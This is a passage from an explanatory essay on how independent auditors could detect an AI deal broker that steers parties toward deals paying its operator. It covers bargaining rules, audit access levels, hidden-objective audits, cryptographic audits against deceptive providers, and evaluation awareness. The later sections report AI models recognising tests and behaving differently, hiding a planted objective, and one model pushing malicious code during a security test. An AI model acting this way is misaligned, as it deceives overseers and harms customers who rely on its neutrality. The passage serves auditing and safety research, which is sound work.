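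An operator could still deliberately declare a lenient rule. But A and B could read the rule before hiring the broker, and B might prefer a broker whose declared rule protects the worse-off party.

### Why an honest broker misses some good deals

All three rules depend on what the parties report, and a party can gain by misreporting. Suppose the broker uses the Nash rule and B claims that walking away is worth 3 more to it than it really is. B's recorded gains all fall by 3, so D1 now scores 18 (6 × 3) and D3 scores 20 (4 × 5). The broker proposes D3, and B's real gain is 8 instead of 6. A has the same incentive to exaggerate. If both exaggerate by 7, no deal appears to benefit both, so neither gains anything.

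Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule for trade between a buyer and a seller can make every worthwhile trade happen while also rewarding honest reports, keeping participation attractive and needing no subsidy. Their theorem applies when the two valuations are private and independent and their possible ranges overlap, so that a trade might or might not be worthwhile.

Suppose an item is worth $60 to the buyer and costs the seller $50. The buyer has no reason to understate its value if its report doesn't affect the price, so the broker could charge it the seller's cost, $50. For the same reason, the broker could pay the seller the buyer's value, $60. Both would report honestly, but someone would have to subsidize the trade by $10. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that any payment scheme that avoids a subsidy must give up one of the other conditions.

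In the standard example, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade is worthwhile whenever v is above c. The best mechanism that needs no subsidy trades only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If x is the gain from a trade (v − c), the average gains are

all worthwhile trades: ∫ x(1 − x) dx from 0 to 1 = 1/6,

best feasible mechanism: ∫ x(1 − x) dx from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

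The best feasible mechanism therefore obtains about 84% of the possible gain. It misses 7/16 (about 44%) of the worthwhile trades, but these have the smallest gains.

One way to reach this result is for both sides to submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this game in 1983. When values and costs range from $0 to $100, it has an equilibrium in which the buyer offers 2/3 of its value plus $8.33, and the seller asks for 2/3 of its cost plus $25. With a value of $60 and a cost of $50, the buyer offers $48.33 and the seller asks for $58.33, so they don't trade. If the buyer's value is $80 instead, it offers $61.67 and they trade at $60. A broker could make these adjustments itself, so that each side's best choice was to report honestly. The same trades would then take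 place.

An auditor who knew the true figures and saw the broker turn down a $10 gain would not have proof of steering, because a neutral broker with this mechanism would have done the same. But the theorem doesn't explain why this broker would miss a trade worth $40, or why it would miss more trades when they pay no fee.

The excuse also no longer applies if the sellers' and buyers' ranges don't overlap. In one of the simulated markets in *Used Car Salesbots?*, a kilogram of rice is worth between $1.20 and $2.10 to the seller and between $2.10 and $3.00 to the buyer. A fixed price of $2.10 would be acceptable to every pair, and nobody would gain by lying.

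Other innocent causes of departures from the declared rule are specific to AI. The AI mediator that Erdogan and colleagues tested did well only when it knew the exact values. With little or coarse information, it did worse than agents that negotiated directly, because the agents could learn from each other's offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could work out what the other side wanted, but their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. A broker with the same weakness would often depart from its declared rule. The auditor should check whether the departures follow the opening offers or the operator's fees.

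AI delegates may also misreport when they have no reason to. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction experiment, honest bidding was always the best choice. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials. Another usually came close but was exact in only 3.3% of trials.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the best-known AI mediator with an explicit rule, writes statements that people with different political views can endorse, rather than brokering deals. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing it with 5,734 people in the UK, most of them in groups of about five.

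Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. A fixed voting rule then picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The participants themselves rank the winners from several separate runs, and the same voting rule picks one. They criticise it, the system writes new versions, and they vote again. Participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time.

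According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the machine drafts 16 statements and keeps one, and it does this four times in each round. Participants therefore vote on four statements, and the machine eliminates the other 60 using predictions alone.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, counts how many people prefer each statement to each of the others. A statement that beats every other statement head to head wins. If none does, the method compares chains of victories. Anyone with the rankings can repeat this calculation, so the design is partly checkable.

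| Step | What an auditor can recompute | What the auditor can't settle this way |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 64 statements | The same drafts, with the saved model and random seeds | What a fairer model would have drafted |
| Predict each person's rankings | The same predictions, with the saved model | Whether the person would agree with them |
| Choose four by predicted vote | The four winners, exactly | Whether better predictions would have changed them |
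| Choose one by real vote | The winner, exactly | How people would have ranked the other 60 |

The final vote is the easiest step to check, because each person can confirm their own ranking. To repeat the earlier steps, an auditor would need both models. The drafting model has 70 billion parameters and the predicting model has 1.4 billion, according to the online explainer *Habermas Machine*. An off-the-shelf substitute might not be good enough. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small predicting model, trained on people's actual rankings, did better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time.

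An operator could steer most easily during drafting. According to the 2026 paper, the machine had no mechanism to make its drafts represent a range of views and only avoided exact repeats. A model trained to avoid a certain compromise could leave it out of all 64 drafts, and every later vote would still be correct. An auditor would need independent searches to find the omitted compromise.

### Votes with only two parties

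The Schulze method would not help A and B much. With two voters, a majority means both of them, so the vote decides only what they already agree on. Both prefer D1 to D4, which eliminates D4, but the other four deals tie.

Chooi and colleagues criticise the method for larger groups too, because a slim majority can override a minority. In their example, a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the method selects the insulting one.

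They propose a standard called the proportional veto core, which gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. For example, 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it. When there are only two parties, either can block a deal if it prefers more than half of the listed deals to that one. In the five-deal example, A blocks D3 and D4, and B blocks D2 and D5, which leaves D1. This rule uses only rankings, so nobody has to quantify B's gain.

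However, the result depends on which deals are on the list. Suppose the broker adds a sixth deal, worth 10 to A and 1 to B, which B would hardly consider. B still prefers three deals to D2, but three is no longer more than half, so B loses its veto. D1 and D2 both survive, and the broker can propose D2. Chooi and colleagues say that anyone applying their standard must carefully choose a source of alternatives that the voters broadly accept. A broker's declaration should therefore specify who draws up the list.

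### Combining language models with Nash bargaining

The Nash rule requires a number for each party's gain from every deal, and people find these numbers hard to give. Language models have made the rule more practical to use. At least one online mediation service has a model interview each party and then compare pairs of draft agreements on that party's behalf. The service's software turns the comparisons into scores and searches for an agreement that rates well under the Nash rule. An auditor could check the final arithmetic in seconds, but the scores would still depend on the model's judgement.

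*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) describes a research system that deliberately departs from the Nash rule. It uses the values that parties state and what they say in conversation, and tries to give each side at least a proportional share. On three sets of simulated and human negotiations, it reduced shortfalls from that share by up to 70-fold compared with the Nash rule, and lost at most 3% of the total gain. Singh notes that no single division does best on every reasonable criterion. A departure from the Nash rule can therefore be an improvement by another standard, and an honest operator would declare that standard instead.

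A broker's use of conversation is harder to audit. Singh points out that the Nash rule uses only declared values. Suppose B gives delivery time a low score but mentions that late deliveries ruined its last season. A good broker would take the remark seriously and might depart from the rule's answer, but a broker that was steering could cite the same remark as an excuse. One solution is for the broker to turn the remark into a revised score and ask B to confirm it before proposing anything.

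Briman and colleagues apply a formula to texts instead of scores. Their mediator converts each group's preferred document into a list of numbers, with similar texts close together, and looks for a compromise with the smallest total distance from the groups' documents, weighted by group size. Anyone can recompute the distances, but they depend on which texts the conversion software places close together. The software might give "delivery within 5 days" and "delivery within 50 days" nearly the same numbers. The formula can also produce ties, because with two parties of equal weight, every point on the straight line between their documents has the same total distance. Briman and colleagues use the weighted average, which here is the midpoint, but another operator could choose a point closer to one party's document.

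### When the broker also writes the scores

The main weakness of this kind of audit is that the rule uses the preferences the broker recorded. If the broker recorded them wrongly, the same error affects both its proposal and the auditor's calculation, so the two still agree.

Suppose B has an outside offer that the broker never asked about, so B's no-deal outcome in the log is 3 too low. Each of B's recorded gains is then 3 too high.

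| Deal | A's recorded gain | B's recorded gain | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 6 | 9 | 54 | 6 |
| D2 | 8 | 7 | 56 | 7 |
| D3 | 4 | 11 | 44 | 4 |
| D4 | 5 | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| D5 | 9 | 5 | 45 | 5 |

D2 now ranks first under both the Nash and worst-off rules. The broker proposes D2, the auditor calculates D2, and the operator passes the audit. The broker followed its declared rule and told neither party anything false, but it left out a question.

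Such gaps can also arise unintentionally. Mediators that question the parties in stages, as in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, stop when they find an efficient deal. D2 is efficient, so an honest mediator of this kind could stop there without scoring D1. The scores may also be more accurate for one party than another. Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or another language.

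Checking the broker's questions one by one may not be enough. Bergen and Kraus's AI interviewer affirmed students too often, even though a separate model reviewed every message before students saw it. The reviewer rejected only 2.6% of the messages, and Bergen and Kraus concluded that messages could look acceptable individually but be harmful together. With stricter review criteria and new instructions for the interviewer, the rejection rate rose to 22.2%. An auditor should also compare whole interviews, for example by counting how often the broker asked each party about its alternatives.

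### Getting scores the auditor can trust

One remedy is to have another organisation interview the parties. Bergen and Kraus's system shows that this division of work is possible. It uses separate modules to talk to the person, predict preferences and review messages, and it can interview each party without any information about the others. An independent interviewer wouldn't need to know the operator's fees either, but it would need a list of the terms under discussion. If the operator wrote that list, it could leave out a term that mattered to B.

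The parties can also check their own scores. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests showing participants the model's predictions so they can correct them, and asking clarifying questions where the predictions are uncertain. In the example, B would see the figure for its no-deal outcome and could point out that it had a better offer, without learning anything about A. Nobody can confirm scores for a thousand deals, but B could check its no-deal outcome, the importance of each term and the ranking of a few sample deals.

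B should confirm the scores before seeing the menu, and someone outside the operator's control should hold a fingerprint of the confirmed scores so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. A busy party may still approve any plausible figure, and a shrewd one may exaggerate, but confirmation at least makes the party, rather than the broker, responsible for the numbers.

A third precaution is to compare the proposal with several rules. D1 wins under the Nash rule, the worst-off rule and the proportional veto core. It also wins under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which compares each party's gain with the most it could get from any deal on the list. D1 gives A 67% of its best possible gain and B 75%, while D2 gives them 89% and 50%. If a broker keeps proposing deals that lose under all of these rules and pay its operator, the operator can't explain this by saying that fairness has many definitions.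 The extra rules help find cases to investigate, but the operator promised to follow only the rule it declared.

Using more rules doesn't correct a wrong score, because every rule uses the same preferences. But the auditor can calculate how wrong a score would have to be to change the result. In the example, D2 overtakes D1 under the Nash and worst-off rules only if the logged value of B's no-deal outcome is more than 2 below its true value. If independent interviews usually agree on that value to within 1, the auditor can be fairly confident in the comparison. If they often differ by 3, a match with the rule or a departure from it is weak evidence in a single case.

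## Independent auditors and the access they need

Most of the tests described so far require the operator to give the auditor a working copy of the broker, its log or its instructions. The operator is usually the company under suspicion. It can limit what the auditor finds by withholding some of this material, and it may tamper with the rest before handing it over.

### What each kind of access allows

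*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the system queries and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and allows the auditor to retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results.

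The table applies similar levels to the five-deal example, where the broker hid D1 and the parties chose D2, which pays the operator a fee.

| Access | What an auditor could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the broker recommends a deal more often when the operator's firm delivers the goods | Why it does so, and what happened to A and B |
| Logs | That the broker found D1 for A and B and dropped it | Whether the log is complete |
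| The model and its instructions | Whether deleting "prefer deals that use our delivery firm" changes the menu | Whether the model also learned a preference in training |
| The model's internal workings | Signs of a preference that no test case has triggered | Whether finding no signs means there is no preference |
| Training records and contracts | Whether training rewarded the model for fee income | How much this affects any particular menu |

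Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least query access, because the answers to queries are direct evidence of how the system behaves, the same test still works after the company replaces the model, and the company can keep its technology secret. They accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

Casper and colleagues give more weight to what queries miss. An auditor limited to queries can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and can't test the system's components separately. If a broker uses one model to search for deals, another to choose the menu and a third to write messages, queries may not show which of them favours D2.

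Query access works fairly well for detecting steering, because steering is an effect on deals and an auditor can measure an effect without knowing its cause. It works less well if the broker steers only in rare cases that the auditor doesn't think to try, such as contracts above $1 million.

Access to logs has a different weakness, because the company may not know where all its records are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across that set a few weeks later while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents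 as serious. The gap looks like an oversight, but an auditor given only the first 141,000 transcripts would probably not have noticed it.

Operators may refuse deeper access because they fear the model will be stolen. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the auditor run any test on the model without being able to copy it. Many operators rent their model from another company, though, so an auditor who wants to look inside it would need that company's cooperation too.

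### Searching a model for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit quirks in the scoring systems that developers use to train AI. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it, because documents in its training data claimed that the scoring systems gave higher scores for this. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it queries, failed.

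The result suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have differed in other ways. The other teams could also search training documents that described the quirks in plain words. An operator that wanted its broker to favour certain deals wouldn't need to write such documents, because it could reward the model whenever a deal paid a fee.

*AuditBench* (2026) expanded the testing to 56 models with planted behaviours, some obvious and some subtle, and used an AI agent as the investigator. The agent did best with black-box tools, although tools that look inside a model sometimes helped. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent when it had to decide how to use them. Behaviours were easier to expose in models that had learned them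 from documents than in models that had learned them from examples. A broker that learned from past negotiations that the operator's firm won would probably resemble the harder group.

The simplest tool for looking inside a model is the linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains with the example of cats. A researcher records the model's internal activity while it processes many texts about cats and averages the recordings. The average gives a direction in the space of possible activity, and the researcher can measure how far the model's activity points that way on a new text.

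An auditor could use a probe to find a direction in the model's activations that represents "this deal uses the operator's delivery firm", then suppress it, rerun the case and see whether D1 returns to the menu. Finding the direction would not by itself prove steering, because a neutral broker must also represent which firm delivers the goods. Nobody seems to have published this suppression test on a broker.

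More ambitious methods try to map everything a model represents. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapping the same model got different results, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind was giving up on fully reverse-engineering models and would concentrate on methods it could test on concrete tasks.

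Researchers have made progress since then. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a 2026 estimate by Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire that roughly 90% of the neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) in one language model each have one main function. Mowshowitz calls this an important advance but doubts that researchers will soon understand models completely. An auditor who knew that a neuron responds to delivery firms still wouldn't know why the broker dropped D1. Auditors could use tools that look inside a model to help choose which cases to replay, but they shouldn't count a clean result as proof of neutrality.

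### When the operator answers auditors differently

All of this assumes that the auditor is testing the broker that customers use. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its Ad Library, a public search tool. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of a company fixing only what its auditors can see. Meta did remove those ads, but the regulators' searches no longer reliably showed how many scams remained.

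Godinot and colleagues calculate the smallest change an operator must make to pass an audit when it knows the questions. They measure the difference in how often two groups, such as men and women applying for loans, get a positive answer. The same measure works for deals. Suppose an auditor gives a broker 400 cases. The operator's firm is part of a certain deal in 200 of them, and an equally good rival takes its place in the other 200. The broker recommends the deal in 112 cases (56%) with the operator's firm and 100 (50%) with the rival. The gap is 6 percentage points and the auditor tolerates 5, so the broker should fail by 1 point.

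The operator can pass by changing two of the 112 recommendations, since 110 out of 200 is 55%. In general, if d is the true gap, ε is the tolerated gap and n_min is the size of the smaller group, it has to change at least

(d − ε) × n_min

answers, here 0.01 × 200 = 2. Unequal groups make this easier. If one group had only 40 cases, a single change there would be enough.

The auditor's defence is to include check questions whose true answers it already knows. If the operator changes any of those answers, the auditor can catch it. With k check questions among n questions, of which the operator changes m, Godinot and colleagues give the chance of detection as

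1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where q is the probability that the operator can't recognise a check question. Suppose it never can (q = 1), and 50 of the 400 questions are checks. If the operator changes two answers, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − 2/400)⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

If the operator changes 40 of the 400 answers, enough to hide a gap of 20 points, an auditor who knows the true answers to 50 of the questions has a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or over 99%, of catching at least one change. Small lies are much harder to catch. If the operator changes only two answers, the auditor would need to know about 310 of the true answers to have a 95% chance of catching a change, and would then hardly need to ask the operator anything.

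For a broker, the best source of check questions would be real use. The auditor could hire pairs of people to pose as customers, save the menus they receive, and later include their cases in the official audit. If the broker showed the undercover customers D2 and D5 but shows the auditor D1, the operator would have to explain the difference. Past customers could also volunteer their menus, but the operator would remember serving them and might guess that their cases were checks.

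### Keeping the auditor's knowledge private

An auditor can also use general knowledge of what honest answers should look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, define the auditor's prior as the set of models that an honest company might plausibly be running. They prove that this prior offers no protection if the company knows it. As long as a model in that set passes the fairness test, the company can give that model's answers to the auditor and keep using its real model for everyone else. An auditor who compares a broker's answers with a published set of sample negotiations can be deceived this way.

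Private data works better. In the proposed audit, the auditor secretly collects cases with known correct answers and flags the company if its answers differ from the correct ones by more than a set amount. A company that changes its answers to look fair usually moves them further from the correct ones. The more unfairness it has to hide, relative to the difference the auditor allows, the easier it is to catch. If the auditor allows too little difference, honest companies will fail too. The theory rules this out by assuming that the company's real model always passes this check, which an auditor couldn't take for granted in practice.

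Correct answers are harder to define for a broker, because D1, D2 and D3 are all defensible deals. The auditor could invent cases in which one deal is clearly best for both parties, but a broker could handle those perfectly and still steer whenever the choice was less clear. Such cases also lose their value once the operator has seen them, so the auditor needs new ones for each audit.

### Hiding the real questions in a larger set

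Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the operator never learns which answers the auditor reads. It has four steps.

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of cases, say 2,000.
2. The operator runs its system on all of them, stores the answers in a table and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 cases at random and retrieves only those answers.
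4. The auditor calculates the gap from those answers and compares the check questions with their known answers.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a method for looking up an entry without revealing which one. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the entry it wants and a 0 for every other entry. The operator's computer multiplies each entry's answer by its encrypted number and adds up the results. The total is the answer the auditor wants, because all the others were multiplied by zero, and only the auditor can decrypt it. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, a lookup in a one-gigabyte table took about 0.12 seconds.

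The cryptography prevents the operator from learning which 400 answers the auditor reads and from changing the table afterwards. It also limits the auditor to those 400 answers, which protects the operator's trade secrets. An operator that wants to cheat therefore has to choose which of the 2,000 answers to falsify without knowing which ones the auditor will read.

How much this helps depends on how sure the operator wants to be of passing. The table continues the example of a 6-point gap and a 5-point tolerance. It assumes equal groups, 50 unrecognisable checks, positive answers about half the time, and an auditor who objects only to a gap in the operator's favour.

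| Operator's situation | Answers changed | Chance of passing | Chance that the checks expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 questions | 2 of 400 | 100% | 22% |
| Doesn't know them, and is honest | 0 of 2,000 | 41% | 0% |
| Doesn't know them, and cheats a little | 10 of 2,000 | 50% | 22% |
| Doesn't know them, and cheats a lot | 84 of 2,000 | 95% | 88% |

Changing 10 answers out of 2,000 is the same proportion as two out of 400, so the checks are no more likely to expose it. The protocol helps because a random sample can turn out badly for the operator, so to pass reliably, the operator has to falsify far more answers than the gap itself requires. The table also shows that 400 questions are too few to measure a 1-point excess, since an operator that should fail would pass 41% of the time even if it answered honestly.

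Godinot and colleagues' formula gives about 220 changes for a 95% chance of passing. That number is sure to be enough, but their proof doesn't show that the operator needs that many, and 84 are enough under the table's assumptions.

They also applied their formulas to three real data sets, on credit card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech, assuming a provider that had to hide half of its unfairness. The protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. With 50 checks, it rose from 68% to 90% for racial differences in the reoffending data, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% in the hate speech data, where one group was very small. These figures are calculated and haven't been tested against someone trying to cheat. The chance doubles because, in all seven comparisons, the provider changes about as many answers as it would take to remove the whole gap instead of half of it.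 A provider willing to accept a greater risk of failing could change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

### Adapting the protocol to a broker that writes prose

Godinot and colleagues tested systems that answer yes or no. Private information retrieval can handle longer answers, so the table could contain menus and messages, but several other things would have to change.

The auditor would need to score each text and know how far changing one text could move the average score. This is easy for a yes-or-no question scored 0 or 1, such as whether the broker recommended a deal that pays the operator. If the auditor instead rates the wording from −1 to 1, one changed text can move the average twice as far, so the operator might need to change only half as many texts to shift it by the same amount.

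The broker's variability is a bigger problem. If a loan model gives a different answer to the same application, someone has changed the system. But a broker may show two different menus for the same case by chance, so one mismatch on a check question is no longer evidence of cheating. The auditor would need repeated runs, as in a replay test, unless the operator fixes the random seed for both customers and auditors.

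The operator can also see all 2,000 cases. If the same negotiation appears twice, once with each delivery firm, the operator can spot the pair and make sure both get the same menu. The auditor could instead include only one version of each negotiation, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' averages. This is less precise than paired testing, so the auditor would need more cases.

A real negotiation goes back and forth, while the protocol retrieves answers that the operator prepared earlier. The auditor could use only the first menu, or send complete scripts with fixed replies from A and B, but either way would learn little about how the broker responds to a refusal.

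Even with these changes, an operator could run a neutral broker on the 2,000 cases and a different one for customers. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't prevent every manipulation of a set that both sides know. Auditors can expose a separate broker only with check questions from real use, so they would still need undercover customers. A broker might also recognise a test without its operator's help.

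### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the company, from external auditors, whom the company hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, who are not hired by the company. An external auditor that gives its client a failing result risks losing the contract. The European Union's Digital Services Act partly addresses this by barring an auditor from auditing the same very large online platform for more than ten years in a row. In some industries, government agencies also audit the auditors.

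The clearest evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then polluted less. Companies that operate AI brokers could similarly pay into a fund that assigns their auditors.

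AI companies still mostly choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access still need its approval to publish.

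Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Excluding customer data would severely limit an audit of a broker, because an auditor can't look for D1 without knowing what A and B told the broker.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for METR, working only from the company's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring. Anthropic had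 the right to redact or veto the review but didn't use it.

The other review drew on much more non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that models from July had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, stated that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A broker's auditor will have to withhold A's and B's secrets, so the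 published audit should include the same kind of statement to let readers know whether the verdict depends on evidence they can't see.

### What happens after a failure

A critical finding doesn't force an AI company to do anything. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic decided days later that its new model had not triggered its threshold for this kind of risk. Mowshowitz thought the decision unjustified. METR's figure was for a somewhat stronger internal model, so it doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic had the final say on its own threshold.

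Reviews can still lead to corrections. In May 2026, METR judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report hadn't adequately supported one of its conclusions. It expected the company to revise the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how the two differed.

A broker's operator could commit in advance to consequences for failing an audit. If an audit found that the broker had shifted toward fee-paying deals by more than a published limit, the operator might have to tell the affected parties, refund its fees and stop using that version of the broker until it passed a new audit. The same consequences should apply if the operator refuses access, because it might otherwise prefer an incomplete audit to a failed one.

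Governments are starting to push for outside audits of AI. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, leading AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could check. Auditing brokers is easier in this respect, because an auditor could already test a claim such as "Moving our fee to another deal changes our recommendations by less than 2 points".

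### Best execution in financial markets

Financial brokers have worked under a comparable duty for decades. A stockbroker can often choose where to send a customer's order, and some trading firms pay brokers for orders, so the broker may profit from a choice that gives the customer a worse price. In the United States, the best execution rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to get customers a price as favourable as possible under prevailing market conditions (Rule 5310). Brokers that don't check every order must review the quality of their trades at least every three months. Brokers must also publish reports on where they send orders and what they are paid for them.

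The duty doesn't prevent every abuse, but it gives regulators a rule to enforce. In 2020, the trading app Robinhood paid $65 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, without admitting or denying them. The regulator found that Robinhood had accepted unusually high payments from trading firms while its customers got worse prices. This cost customers $34.1 million, even after accounting for the commissions they had saved.

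An AI broker's operator could similarly be required to compare its menus with independent searches every three months and to publish how often its deals earn it a fee. But a stockbroker's regulator can compare each trade with the prices on offer at that moment, whereas a supply contract with 20 open terms has no public price. A stockbroker also owes the duty to one customer at a time, while A and B are both the AI broker's customers. A better price for one is a worse price for the other, so "as favourable as possible" has no clear meaning until the operator declares how it will balance their interests.

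## What a capable broker could still do unseen

An operator can falsify its answers to an auditor, but a capable broker might pass an audit without that help. Some kinds of steering leave the same evidence as honest work in at least one test. Another test detects most of these kinds better, but none catches every case.

### Behaving well when tested

A test shows how a broker treats its customers only if the broker behaves the same way in tests as it does in real use. Language models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means the model rated every test as more test-like than every real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,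 the newest model scored highest.

The scores are probably an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them to look. Most of the transcripts were chats and coding sessions, so a broker might do better or worse with negotiations. Differences between the models that wrote the AI's replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed, so when auditors use AI models to play A and B, writing style alone can make a case look suspicious.

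It is harder to say how much recognition changes behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test of how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%.

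The later models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs. The institute therefore couldn't tell whether the later models behaved better or only recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

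A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It may have behaved worse because it thought nobody would come to harm. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. It cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's statements about being tested had little effect on its answers, and Schoen and colleagues, who found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions.

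Telling a model outright that it is in a test has a clearer effect. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four openly available models that a conversation was a scored safety test. The models refused harmful requests 13.8 percentage points more often than without the notice.

Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so an auditor can't reliably find and discard the affected runs by reading the broker's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and the older Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in just 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

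Donnelly and colleagues also tried to detect silent recognition from inside a model. They trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then applied three families of methods for analysing a model's internal activity, none of which used information about what the sign meant. None consistently did better than chance.

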